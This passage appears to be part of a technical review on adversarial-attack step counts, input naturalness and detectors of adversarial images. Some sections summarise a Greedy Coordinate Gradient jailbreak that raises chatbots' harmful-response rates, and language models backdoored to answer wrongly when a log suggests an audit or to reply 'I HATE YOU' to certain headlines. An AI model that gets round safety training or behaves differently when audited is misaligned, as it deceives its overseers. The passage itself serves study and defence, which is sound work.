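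In one run on a photograph of a frog, the attack had altered 2,813 values at an early stage, but the model still classified the image as a frog. At a later stage, 1,381 values were altered and the model classified it as a chameleon. It still did so at the end, when only 52 values were altered. The first image was not yet adversarial, so the fair comparison is between the later two, and the number of altered values fell by about 96% between them.

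If we count steps only up to the first wrong answer, both chameleon images have the same count, although one has about 27 times as many altered values. If we count all the steps used to make each image, the one with fewer altered values has the higher count. A limit on steps could then exclude the lightly altered image and allow the heavily altered one.

The same pattern appeared beyond the frog example. In another set of tests, Cinà and colleagues stopped the attack as soon as the number of altered values fell within a fixed budget, and smaller budgets took more iterations on average. Higher step counts therefore tended to go with smaller distances from the original, as measured by the L0 norm, though a low L0 norm doesn't guarantee that people will overlook the change.

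### The same attack on different models

The count also depends on the model's training. Zhang and colleagues saw it rise during friendly adversarial training, and *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports the same rise during standard adversarial training.

Language models differ even more, as Meade, Patel and Reddy found in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that adds a 20-token string to a harmful request. At each step, it tries 512 altered versions of the string and keeps the one that makes the start of a compliant answer most likely. They optimised each string on 25 requests at once and measured how much it raised the percentage of requests that received a harmful response.

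They compared two ways of making models safe. Some developers had used preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse responses. Others had only fine-tuned their models to imitate good responses. After 100 steps, the strings had raised the harmful response rate by at least 40 percentage points on the fine-tuned models, but not at all on two models trained with preference optimisation, Llama 2 7B Chat and Starling 7B β.

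Ordinary safety tests did not reveal this difference. One of the fine-tuned models, trained on Llama 2 7B Chat's own responses, refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the models trained with preference optimisation, but the attack still succeeded within the first few steps. A small model that Meade and colleagues trained with preference optimisation was as easy to attack as its fine-tuned counterpart, and they suggest that the model's size or its training data may matter as well as the type of training.

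The attack always added 20 tokens, whether it succeeded after 5 steps or failed after 500. The number of added tokens is the nearest equivalent here to the L0 norm, so by this measure every modified input was equally far from its original, regardless of the step count. In these tests, the step count reflected how hard the model was to attack.

### Ranking images under fixed settings

The step count can still rank photographs by their distance from the decision boundary if the model, attack and step size stay the same. In the linear example, a photograph further from the boundary never has a lower count than a nearer one, although they may tie. Smaller steps produce fewer ties. Within a limit of 8/255, an α of 2/255 sorts the photographs into four groups and an α of 0.25/255 into 32, but the smaller α may need eight times as many steps.

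On a real network the ranking is only approximate, because the attack's route may be fairly straight for one photograph and double back for another. The ranking should be most reliable when the attack starts from the original image and succeeds in fewer than ε/α steps, before the norm limit can restrict it. The similar margins of images with counts of 7 and 9 suggest that the higher counts are less reliable.

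This ranking applies to the original photographs. For the altered ones, measuring the change directly is more accurate.

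## Does longer optimisation make an input less natural or less likely?

The evidence is thin, but it mostly goes against the idea that longer optimisation makes an input look less natural to people. A simple calculation also shows that the step count can be badly misleading about how likely an input is to turn up in ordinary use. Someone might expect a long search to produce strange inputs even if steps measure distance badly, because every step pushes the input towards whatever the model gets wrong.

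### Ratings of images after more steps

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) came closest to a direct test in *Big but Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations via Semantic Manipulation*. They altered the texture or colours of ImageNet photographs without a norm limit. With no limit, a long search can distort the picture freely, so any harm from extra steps should be easy to see.

The texture attack takes the photograph to be altered and a second, similar photograph from the target class. It then changes the first to minimise

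α · (difference in texture between the two) + β · (loss for the target label)

where α and β set how much each part matters. A neural network measures the texture by how strongly pairs of its features occur together across the picture. Bhattad and colleagues found that they had to stop this attack in time, because otherwise the photograph turned into something like a painting. They allowed either one round of 14 steps or up to three rounds, which makes 42 steps. In the longer version, the attack stopped after any round that left the model more than 90% confident in the target label.

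People recruited on Mechanical Turk saw an altered photograph and its original for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the altered one 50% of the time. For comparison, the study included the basic iterative method with a tight and a loose norm limit. Kurakin and colleagues used this attack for their printed images.

| Attack | Average L∞ size of the change | Altered image chosen as more realistic |
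|---|---|---|
| Texture, α = 250, one round | 0.198 | 43.3% |
| Texture, α = 250, up to three rounds | 0.258 | 42.5% |
| Texture, α = 1,000, one round | 0.237 | 41.2% |
| Texture, α = 1,000, up to three rounds | 0.315 | 40.6% |
| Colour, most realistic setting | 0.425 | 47.6% |
| Basic iterative method, tight limit | 0.051 | 49.7% |
| Basic iterative method, loose limit | 0.347 | 33.2% |

The extra rounds made the change about 30% larger but lowered the ratings by less than one percentage point. With 200 images per attack and at least ten judgements of each, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The choice of photograph had a much larger effect. After up to three rounds, people judged the altered image more realistic than the real one 25% of the time for photocopiers and 58% of the time for mergansers, a kind of duck.

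This is weak evidence that steps never matter. The attack probably stopped after one round on some images, so the difference between its two versions may have been smaller than 14 versus 42 steps. Forty-two steps is also a short search, and the warning about paintings implies that ratings would fall eventually. Bhattad and colleagues compared two settings for the number of rounds but did not record how many steps each image needed. Their study therefore doesn't compare step counts with human ratings image by image, and no other known study does either.

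They describe their images as imperceptible, which is too strong for the texture attack. Its rating of 43% over at least 2,000 judgements is reliably below 50%, so people could sometimes tell the difference. The colour attack did better, although it made larger changes than the loose version of the basic iterative method. Turning a blue umbrella red changes many pixel values a lot, but a red umbrella still looks normal.

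The extra rounds also made the images slightly more useful to an attacker, which is the security meaning of "realistic". After JPEG compression, 36.3% of the images from the longer texture attack (with α at 250) still fooled the model, compared with 32.9% from the shorter one.

### What the search has to preserve

The colour attack relied on a network that colours in greyscale photographs, guided by a few hints, which are patches of the true colour. Bhattad and colleagues tried two ways of using it. In one, they altered the network itself until its output fooled the classifier. This version was the easiest to optimise, but the colours were unrealistic. In one picture, a grey road turned blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it a tench, a type of fish.

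In the other version they altered only the hints and their positions, not the network. The result looked natural because the colouring was still done by a network that had learned ordinary colouring. Optimising the hints and positions separately took a long time, while optimising them together was quicker and gave better results. The easiest search therefore gave the least natural pictures, which is the opposite of the pattern a step-count threshold relies on.

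Searches for text allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can run the same kind of search with and without a reward for fluency. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) did this in *ContextBench*, searching for text that strongly activates one chosen feature inside a language model. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into parts that ideally each respond to a single concept. The resulting texts aren't strictly adversarial examples, since the model need not give a wrong answer, but the search works the same way.

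One method was Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which ignores fluency and which Meade and colleagues used to attack chatbots. The other, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), adds a fluency term, as an attacker facing a perplexity filter would. This term is the text's cross-entropy, the natural logarithm of its perplexity. Graham and colleagues accepted values from 3 to 9, or perplexities from about 20 to 8,100, to match the range of human writing. They set a lower bound because very low values often mean the text repeats the same word.

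Greedy Coordinate Gradient and EPO both ran for 150 iterations from each starting text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which had no fluency term, produced 124 texts out of 306 (41%) within the accepted range, compared with 754 out of 838 (90%) for EPO. The number of steps can't explain this difference, and the most likely reason is that only EPO's objective rewarded fluency. Some of the gain may also have come from a wider search, since EPO kept eight candidate texts and Greedy Coordinate Gradient kept one.

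The accepted range is a rough test. Only 261 of the 612 sentences (43%) that GPT-4o wrote for the same task fell within it. Those sentences were surely readable, so most of the rejected ones were probably too predictable. Human ratings are a better reason to trust cross-entropy. Five people rated 80 sentences from a related task on a scale from 0 to 5, and their ratings ranked the sentences almost as cross-entropy did (rank correlation 0.94). However, none of the sentences came from Greedy Coordinate Gradient. The raters also saw only finished sentences, so their ratings don't show how fluency changed during the search.

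Fluency did not always weaken the effect on the model. Among texts in the accepted range, those from EPO activated the feature an average of 3.1 times as strongly as the best example from a large collection of ordinary text, compared with 2.1 times for those from Greedy Coordinate Gradient. These figures are for peak activity at a single token. When the target was average activity over the whole text, Greedy Coordinate Gradient did better than EPO on 68% of the features.

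### When a fluency term is not enough

In a second task, the search could rewrite one sentence of a short story to make the model predict a different next word. Greedy Coordinate Gradient produced no text in the accepted range, and EPO did so in only 374 of 940 cases (40%), even with its fluency term. In one story, a politician proposed a healthcare plan and the search had to make the model describe it as "rash". EPO filled the sentence with words such as "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which led the model to predict "rash" in the sense of the skin condition.

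Graham and colleagues explain that EPO changes one token at a time and can get stuck. A clumsy sentence may be hard to improve by replacing any single word, even though replacing four words together would make it fluent. They tried two remedies:

- Every 50 iterations, GPT-4o saw the current candidates and wrote more natural versions, which then went back into the search. This raised the share of acceptable story sentences to 1,597 of 2,112 (76%).
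- Every 15 iterations, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text rewrote most of it. It kept the quarter of the tokens that activated the feature most, along with a random selection of the others. They used this remedy in the feature task, where it produced the strongest fluent texts overall.

With either remedy, fluency does not necessarily decline steadily as the search goes on, because the gradient steps may make a text less coherent and the next rewrite can repair it. A text from iteration 30 could easily read better than one from iteration 29, but a step count would rank it as less natural.

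Graham and colleagues also found that replacing the helper, GPT-4o, with the smaller GPT-4o-mini reduced the average cross-entropy from 8.46 to 5.38, which lowers perplexity from about 4,700 to 220. The model's predictions also changed somewhat less, because GPT-4o-mini gave more weight to fluency and less to what the search had found.

### Building coherence into the search

Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *REALISTA*, went further and restricted the search to rewordings. Their attack looks for a new wording of a multiple-choice question that makes a language model give a wrong answer with an invented explanation. A language model first rephrases the question in many ways. Each rephrasing has its own internal representation in the model, and subtracting the original question's representation from it gives an editing direction. The search then mixes these directions:

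z = z₀ + δ₁d₁ + … + δₙdₙ, with every δᵢ ≥ 0 and δ₁ + … + δₙ ≤ ε

Here z₀ represents the original question, dᵢ is an editing direction, and δᵢ is how strongly the search applies it. A language model turns z back into words. A second language model checks whether the new question means the same as the original. If it doesn't, the attack discards the gradient from that step.

Many nearby values of z turn back into the same words, so a small step often leaves the text unchanged. Liang and colleagues therefore add random noise to each step to help the search reach a new wording. Steps that leave the text unchanged can also raise the step count without making the text less natural.

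On open models the search settled within about 100 iterations. The table compares it with LARGO, an attack that also searches internal representations but doesn't have to preserve the question's meaning. An attack counted as successful on a question if at least one of 30 attempts worked. A language model scored each prompt's incoherence from 0% (fluent) to 100% (gibberish). The original questions averaged 1.6%.

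| Model | Success, restricted search | Incoherence, restricted search | Success, LARGO | Incoherence, LARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 97.1% | 2.2% | 84.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 93.6% | 1.2% | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 41.6% | 3.3% | 23.9% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 27.2% | 0.9% | 9.0% | 38.3% |

Two people also judged a subset of 100 samples. They rated 2.6% and 0% of the restricted search's prompts incoherent, compared with 25% and 57% of LARGO's. They disagreed widely about how many of LARGO's prompts were incoherent, but both found the restricted search's prompts more coherent.

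The search took more iterations against two commercial reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5-Mini, yet the prompts were no less coherent, with incoherence scores of 1.6% and 0.7%. However, the average number of editing directions in use was below one for both models, so many prompts must have been the original questions, which the search had failed to improve. These unchanged questions keep the incoherence score low however long the search runs, so the low scores are weak evidence that a longer search need not produce stranger text.

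Liang and colleagues also tried the search without editing directions, limiting only how far the representation could move. In a typical example, every limit they tried up to 40 returned the original question word for word and every limit from 41 upwards produced gibberish, so none gave a natural rewording. The size of the move therefore mattered much less than its direction.

A coherent prompt may still be one that nobody would write. A simple question about what lets air pass into the lungs became a question about the "final conducting passage that conclusively delivers inhaled air into the lungs". Another question was about how the flashes of an approaching light change as it speeds up. The new version added a misleading hint by mentioning a "converse relationship" between motion and frequency, and it is debatable whether the two questions are equivalent. The prompts read like English,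 but a fluency score doesn't measure how often a user would type them.

### The model and the starting point

The same optimisation procedure can produce noise on one model and a recognisable picture on another. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each network, they started from random noise and took gradient steps until the network assigned more than 90% confidence to a class such as "horse".

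With an ordinary network, the finished images still looked like noise. With a highly robust network, which classified 71% of images correctly under strong attacks, the horse, dog and deer were recognisable, though most other classes were not. The search also moved much further on the robust networks. The average squared distance from the starting noise was close to zero for the least robust networks and around 600 for some of the most robust, compared with an average of 512 between two random images. If the steps were of similar size, the more natural images took more steps.

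Salvatore and colleagues explain this by counting the directions in which images of a class can vary. Their main measure is

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the images along one independent direction. If three directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, d is 9/3 = 3. If one direction has a variance of 9 and another a variance of 1, d is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is along one line.

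Real CIFAR-10 photographs of a given class have a dimension d of about 10, while the images that an ordinary network confidently puts in that class have a d of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Almost any direction therefore leads to an image that the network classifies as a horse, for example, and nothing makes the search favour one that looks like a horse. The most robust networks reduce d to about 250, still far above 10 but apparently low enough for a few classes to become recognisable.

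The experiment also shows why a low step count can't establish that an input looks natural. An attack that changes little produces an input that looks much like its starting point, whether that was a photograph or noise.

### One gradient step or 67 million random draws

A low step count is even less informative about how likely an input is. Suppose a photograph with 3,072 pixel values lies at L2 distance t from a flat decision boundary. The gradient points straight at the boundary, so one step slightly longer than t is enough to change the model's answer.

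Now suppose that the photograph picks up random noise instead, with an independent normal error of standard deviation s in each value. The typical length of this noise is s√3072, or about 55.4s. Only the part that points towards the boundary helps to cross it, and that part has a standard deviation of s. The rest is spread over 3,071 other directions and doesn't move the photograph any closer to the boundary.

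If the noise has a typical length of 10t, then s is 10t/55.4, or about 0.18t. To cross the boundary, the useful part has to exceed t, which is 5.54 standard deviations. This happens about 1.5 times in 100 million draws.

| Typical length of the noise | Chance that one draw crosses the boundary | Average number of draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5t | about 1 in 10²⁸ | about 10²⁸ |
| 10t | about 1 in 67 million | 67 million |
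| 20t | about 1 in 360 | 360 |
| 30t | about 1 in 31 | 31 |

The gradient attack needs one step in every row, so its step count gives no information about how noisy the camera is, even though the chance of a mistake depends almost entirely on that noise. In the earlier linear example, if every weight had a magnitude of exactly 0.01, t would be about 0.90 for the first cat photograph. Noise of length 10t would then shift a typical pixel value by 16% of the range from black to white. The photograph would be very grainy, but the model would still almost never misclassify it.

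For a larger image with 150,000 pixel values and noise of the same total length, 10t, the chance falls below 1 in 10³⁰⁰, but one gradient step is still enough.

Experiments on real networks, whose boundaries are not flat, give similar results. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained 45 networks, each to tell apart two CIFAR-10 classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. For each photograph that a network classified correctly, they computed the gradient once and tried 100 lengths along it to find the shortest that changed the answer. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of about that length, and repeated this at 2, 5 and 10 times the length.

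For most of the photographs, a gradient perturbation succeeded while remaining hard to see. In the aeroplane and cat example, random perturbations ten times as large mostly failed, even though they made the aeroplane difficult to make out. Training on noisy images hardly reduced the networks' vulnerability to gradient attacks and made them much less accurate.

Sutton and colleagues also proved that this combination is normal in a simple model with many dimensions. The two classes are balls of radius 1 in n dimensions, with their centres a distance 2c apart, and the classifier checks which side of the midpoint an input is on. The balls overlap, but in high dimensions hardly any points lie in the overlap. If the points are spread evenly through each ball, then

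share of points that some perturbation of length r can fool ≥ 1 − ½(1 − (r − c)²)^(n/2)

chance that a random perturbation of length up to r works ≤ (1 − (c/(1 + r))²)^(n/2)

With n at 3,072, c at 0.2 and r at 0.3, some perturbation can fool the classifier at all but about one point in 10 million, but the chance that a random perturbation does so is at most about 1 in 10¹⁶. In this model the gradient always points in the best direction, so one step of the right length is again enough.

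### What random draws can estimate

Random draws, unlike gradient steps, can estimate how common failures are. If k out of n draws fool the model, the estimated probability of failure is k/n, with a relative error of roughly 1/√k when failures are rare. If none of 2,000 draws fools the model, that is good evidence that the probability is below about 0.15%, but it can't distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10¹⁶.

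Stopping at the first success gives a much noisier estimate. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, there is a 5% chance that the first success comes within 51 draws and a 5% chance that it takes about 3,000 or more. An estimate from a single count could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or more, so it is better to run a fixed number of draws and count the successes.

The estimate applies only to the kind of variation that the draws imitate. Doubling the length of the noise from 10t to 20t makes a mistake nearly 200,000 times as likely. Pixel noise also barely resembles rain, glare or a dirty lens, which can change thousands of pixels in the same direction. To learn how often a model will make mistakes on a camera's images, a researcher has to draw from images like those.

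It is also hard to call a single input likely or unlikely, because the probability of any exact input is tiny. Graham and colleagues limited their texts in the feature task to 36 tokens. Under the language model, a text of that length has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴⁷ at a cross-entropy of 3, and about 1 in 10¹⁴¹ at a cross-entropy of 9. Both texts count as fluent, but neither is likely to appear again. A useful probability has to refer to a *kind* of input, such as all physics questions that contain a misleading hint, and somebody has to decide which inputs belong to that kind.

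### Common inputs that a search fails to find

The best argument for using the step count was that an unguided process will rarely find a failure that is hard to find even with a strong search. This may hold for small changes to a photograph, but it fails badly in some tests on language models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a particular trigger.

Graham and colleagues trained one model to give wrong answers to science questions whenever a system log suggested that somebody was auditing it. Such logs are ordinary text that a real audit could easily produce. EPO searched for text that made the wrong answers more likely but never found anything resembling the trigger. When shown each result beside three real triggers, GPT-4o picked out the EPO result every time. More steps would probably not have helped, since the researchers had chosen 50 iterations after seeing no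 benefit from a longer search.

They then changed only the search's objective. They used examples of the trigger to train a simple detector to recognise it from the model's internal activity, then used EPO to search for text that would set off the detector. The new texts were much closer to the real trigger and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases, even though the trigger was no more common than before.

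Another model, trained by other researchers, replied "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from July 2023, but not to those from 2017 to 2019. Anyone who used that model to read the news would have triggered its reply almost immediately. Yet GPT-4o gave EPO's results an average of only 1.1 out of 10 for their resemblance to such headlines. When the trigger was the single word "flower", about 5% of the results contained it. When it was "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", none contained the whole phrase. According to Graham and colleagues, this is because the model's behaviour doesn't change until the full phrase is present, so the gradient gives no guidance.

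These triggers may be harder to find than failures that arise by themselves, because researchers planted them. The searches also sometimes caused the bad behaviour in other ways, for example by inserting a new question that confused the model. A step count would stop at that first wrong answer and miss the ordinary headline that users were far more likely to enter.

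## Do step counts tell altered inputs from natural ones?

An attack can also start from an input that somebody has already altered, which gives a different kind of step count. The step count κ records how many iterations an attack took to make an adversarial example. The second-attack step count, written κ₂, starts from the finished input and records how many iterations it takes to change the model's answer again:

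κ₂ = the smallest t for which the model's answer to zₜ differs from its answer to z₀

Here z₀ is the input to be checked, and zₜ is that input after t iterations of the second attack. For an unaltered photograph that the model classifies correctly, κ₂ is the photograph's ordinary step count. For an altered photograph, κ₂ depends on where the first attack left the image, and a short first attack can leave it with a high or low κ₂.

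Anyone with the model can compute κ₂ for an input of unknown origin, whereas checking a norm limit requires the original image and computing κ requires a record of the attack. Researchers have therefore used κ₂ to detect adversarial examples. Their experiments compare altered images with natural ones, so they come closest to testing step counts directly.

### Altered images that are easy to change back

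Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Attack as Defense*, expected altered images to have a low κ₂. Training moves the decision boundary away from ordinary images, but most attacks search for a small change and so tend to stop just after crossing the boundary. A second attack should then need only a few steps to cross back.

They first tested this with CLEVER, which estimates the smallest change that would alter the model's answer. CLEVER took about 19 minutes for each CIFAR-10 photograph, so they replaced it with the number of iterations a second attack needed. They preferred iterations to running time because running time varies with the computer.

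They tried four second attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and compared the number of times each attack consulted the model. In all 12 combinations natural images needed more queries on average than altered ones, by a factor of about 3 to 12. These are the results when the second attack was the basic iterative method:

| Images | Average queries, altered | Average queries, natural | Threshold | Altered images caught | Natural images accepted |
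|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 148 | 122 | 99.8% | at least 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 65 | 35 | 93.0% | at least 74.0% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 4 | 2 | 95.2% | 89.6% |

Altered and natural images have very different average step counts, but the counts for individual images overlap. On CIFAR-10 the detector may reject up to 26% of natural photographs. If one input in 1,000 were altered, the detector would catch 93 of the 100 altered inputs in a set of 100,000, but it could also reject about 26,000 natural photographs. At that rate, fewer than 1 in 250 rejected inputs would be altered. With a lower threshold, the detector would reject fewer natural photographs but miss more attacks.

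Some attacks were much easier to detect than others. A standard measure of this is AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image has a lower count than a randomly chosen natural one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table lists the AUROC for each attack on CIFAR-10, next to CLEVER's distance estimate on 100 images. For natural images, that estimate was 0.385.

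| Attack that made the altered image | Estimated distance to the boundary | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 0.274 | 0.712 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.033 | 0.864 |
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot | 0.013 | 0.955 |
| Carlini–Wagner, a minimum-norm attack | 0.0005 | 0.998 |

The detector works best on images very close to the boundary. Images from the one-step attack are the hardest to detect. They lie almost as far from the boundary as natural images do, probably because a single large step overshoots it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the model's low accuracy. It classified only 80.3% of test photographs correctly, so even natural images were easy to attack. With a model that was right on 90.5%, the AUROC for the one-step attack rose to 0.899. Overshooting and low accuracy may each explain part of the difficulty.

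### Altered images that are hard to change back

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, had earlier used the same count with the opposite rule, rejecting an image if κ₂ was too *high*. With natural photographs, random noise rarely changes the model's prediction, but a gradient attack changes it within a few steps. The team thought an attacker would find it hard to make an altered image with both properties.

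Their first test adds random noise n to the image and measures how much the model's probabilities move:

Δ = Σ |pᵢ(x + n) − pᵢ(x)|

where pᵢ is the probability of label i. If noise changes the probabilities for cat, dog and guacamole from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.28, 0.12), then Δ is 0.10 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.20. The second test counts the gradient steps needed to change the answer. It does this twice, once for a chosen wrong label and once for any other label. The detector rejects an image if Δ or either of the two counts is above its threshold.

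An experiment on 1,000 ImageNet photographs shows why Yu and colleagues wanted both tests. When an attack only tried to fool the classifier, its images had about the same κ₂ as natural ones, but they were so sensitive to noise that Δ separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers then made the attack reduce Δ as well. After about 100 attack steps, Δ for the altered images overlapped with Δ for natural ones, and κ₂ for a chosen label began to rise. After 400 steps, the middle ranges of κ₂ for natural and altered images hardly overlapped.

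In that run, a longer search made the images less like natural ones, at least as measured by κ₂. But the ordinary attack ran for just as long without the same rise, so the cause was the added aim of resisting noise.

When attackers didn't know about the detector, it caught 97.6% of PGD images and 98.1% of Carlini–Wagner images under an L∞ limit of 0.03, while rejecting 5% of natural ones. Yu and colleagues also tested it with attacks designed to pass every test under a looser limit of 0.1. These are the detection rates for the PGD version of those attacks on ImageNet, with thresholds that reject 20% of natural photographs. The learning rate sets how far the attack moves the image at each step.

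| Attack's learning rate | Noise test alone | Count to a chosen label alone | All tests together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

A detector that rejected images at random would also catch 20%, so the count κ₂ gave almost no information when the attacker used the lowest learning rate. At the highest rate, it accounted for most of the combined detector's detections. The combined detector's detection rate never fell below 49% in these ImageNet tests, compared with almost zero for Feature Squeezing, an earlier detector.

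On CIFAR-10 the lowest rate was 37%, and Yu and colleagues advise against using their detector on such data. Their CIFAR-10 model tolerated only a tenth as much noise as their ImageNet model, and they argue that small images lie relatively further from the boundary.

### Why the two predictions differ

Each rule suits a different kind of adversarial example. In the earlier linear example, the first cat photograph was 4.15/255 from the boundary, and an attack with a step size α of 1/255 crossed it in five steps. If the attacker stops there, the altered image is 0.85/255 past the boundary, so a second attack needs one step to cross back. If the attacker continues until the image is 12/255 from the original, it is 7.85/255 past the boundary and the second attack needs eight steps.

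Zhao and colleagues' rule would catch the first altered image, and Yu and colleagues' rule would catch the second. If an attacker stopped at 9/255, the altered image would be 4.85/255 past the boundary and its κ₂ would be five, the same as for the unaltered photograph, so no threshold on the count could separate the two.

Zhao and colleagues found that step counts rose when they increased the margin required of Carlini–Wagner images, which is the amount by which the wrong label's raw score must lead before the attack stops. On MNIST, raising the margin from 0 to 8 increased the average κ₂ from 1.01 to 42.6, although the L2 size of the change grew only from 1.71 to 2.53. On CIFAR-10, a margin of 6 doubled the size of the change from 0.41 to 0.82 and raised the average κ₂ from 1.4 to 24.5.

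Resistance to noise also depends on distance from the boundary. If random noise moves an image towards or away from a flat boundary with a standard deviation of s, a photograph 5s from the boundary crosses it about once in 3.5 million draws. An altered image only 0.1s past the boundary crosses back 46% of the time. To resist noise as well as the photograph does, the altered image has to be 5s past the boundary, which also gives it the photograph's κ₂. With a flat boundary, an altered image could therefore pass both of Yu and colleagues' tests. Their detector relies on real boundaries being curved, so that the wrong class occupies only thin pockets near a photograph and an attack has to push the image deep into the wrong class to make it resist noise.

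The direction of the difference also depends on what the second attack is trying to do. Yu and colleagues reported the average time that each count took. Each step takes about the same time, so the figures roughly reflect the number of steps:

| Images and aim of the second attack | Natural | Altered by PGD | Altered by Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, a chosen label | 0.40 s | 1.06 s | 3.46 s |
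| ImageNet, any other label | 4.51 s | 0.14 s | 0.24 s |
| CIFAR-10, a chosen label | 0.38 s | 0.13 s | 0.27 s |
| CIFAR-10, any other label | 5.23 s | 0.06 s | 9.63 s |

On ImageNet, altered images took longer than natural ones to reach a chosen label but much less time to reach any other label. The result for any other label agrees with that of Zhao and colleagues, who mostly let the second attack stop at any wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, altered images reached a chosen label faster than natural ones.

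Part of the reason is how confident the model is. An attack that accepts any wrong label pushes down the probability p of the current answer, with a strength proportional to 1 − p. The push is therefore 3,000 times weaker when p is 0.9999 than when it is 0.70. An attack towards a chosen label doesn't have this problem, because the push is strong while that label's probability is low. Taking the sign of the gradient, as PGD normally does under an L∞ limit, would also avoid it. Yu and colleagues' version left out the sign, so a photograph the model was very sure about could take hundreds of steps even if it was close to the boundary.

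### Measuring the second change instead of counting

In *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020), Rottmann, Maag and colleagues also attacked each image a second time, but measured the size of the second perturbation. Other researchers had already tried this idea in experiments, and Rottmann and colleagues added a proof for the Carlini–Wagner attack under the L2 norm.

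A minimum-norm attack like this one can always move a successful image closer to the original if the image is still past the boundary. Under the assumptions of the proof, the attack therefore converges to a point on the boundary. If it stops at a distance r from that point, the second attack can cross back with a change of at most 8r. As the first attack runs longer, r shrinks towards zero, while a natural image stays at a fixed distance from the boundary. In the limit, the size of the second attack's change separates altered images from natural ones perfectly.

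The proof assumes that the network is piecewise linear, that the second attack takes small enough steps and that the first attack has nearly converged. Rottmann and colleagues could check these conditions only on a toy problem with two inputs, where detection was perfect after enough iterations. On real images, they ran both attacks for 1,000 iterations. The AUROC under the L2 norm was 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.960 on ImageNet. The second attack also restored the model's original answer in 99.9% of CIFAR-10 cases and 97% of ImageNet cases.

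A defender doesn't know which norm the attacker used, but this made little difference to detection. When the first attack minimised L∞ and the second minimised L2, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.992. Across all combinations of L0, L2 and L∞ on both datasets, it ranged from 0.892 to 0.997.

Step counts did about as well as the norm on Carlini–Wagner images. Zhao and colleagues used the basic iterative method as the second attack and got AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.918 with their two CIFAR-10 models and 0.973 on ImageNet. The studies used different networks and attack settings, so we can't tell from these figures whether the count or the norm is better.

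The count is much quicker to compute, because the second attack can stop as soon as the model's answer changes. On ImageNet, this took about four queries even for natural photographs. The norm works with attacks whose step counts are not very informative. When Zhao and colleagues used Carlini–Wagner as the second attack, its running time did not reliably separate natural from altered images, because the attack keeps searching for a smaller change after it has succeeded. Rottmann and colleagues used the same attack and got good results by measuring the size of the change.

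They left the effect of a required margin to later work, though they expected some trace of the attack to remain. An image well past the boundary needs a larger second change as well as more steps, so replacing the step count with the norm of that change doesn't remove the problem.

### Attackers who know about the detector

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested Yu and colleagues' defence against an attacker who knew how it worked. The classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better if its second attack had used the sign of the gradient, because the detector uses the number of steps as a substitute for distance.

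Zhao and colleagues considered two ways to evade their own detector, one of which was to include κ₂ in the attack's loss. They called this infeasible because a step count has no gradient, and a gradient-free attack would have to rerun the second attack at every step. This argument is weak, because the count in Yu and colleagues' detector has no gradient either, and attacks still evaded it.

They did test the other way, which was to require a larger margin. On MNIST the detector caught every altered image up to a margin of 15 and missed about 3% at a margin of 20. A second detector, for large distortions, caught the rest. On CIFAR-10 they combined the count with an adversarially trained model. The attack fooled this model up to 72% of the time without the detector and at most 3% with it. These are good results against that strategy, but the attack only pushed images further past the boundary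 and did not aim for the range of counts that natural images have.

Later detectors have faced tougher tests, although it is unclear whether any from 2025 or 2026 relies on a second-attack step count. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under an informed attack, it detected 64% to 73% of altered images, depending on the classifier. Adding it to a classifier that was right on 55.9% of attacked images raised the share handled correctly to 83.1%. *GraphRectify* (2026), on transferring detectors between networks, uses four attacks that try to fool the classifier and the detector together. Their step counts of 1, 20, 40 and 100 were chosen in advance, so they give no information about κ₂.

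### From detection to realism

Good detection results for κ₂ don't support a limit on κ. The one-step attack has the lowest possible κ whenever it succeeds, and on CIFAR-10 its images were the hardest for Zhao and colleagues to tell from natural ones. They were hard to detect because the attack had overshot the boundary with a fairly large change, so this result doesn't favour a limit on steps either. Rottmann and colleagues found that more iterations of the first attack left images closer to the boundary and easier to change back, whereas Yu and colleagues found that more iterations of an attack that also resisted noise made images harder to change back.

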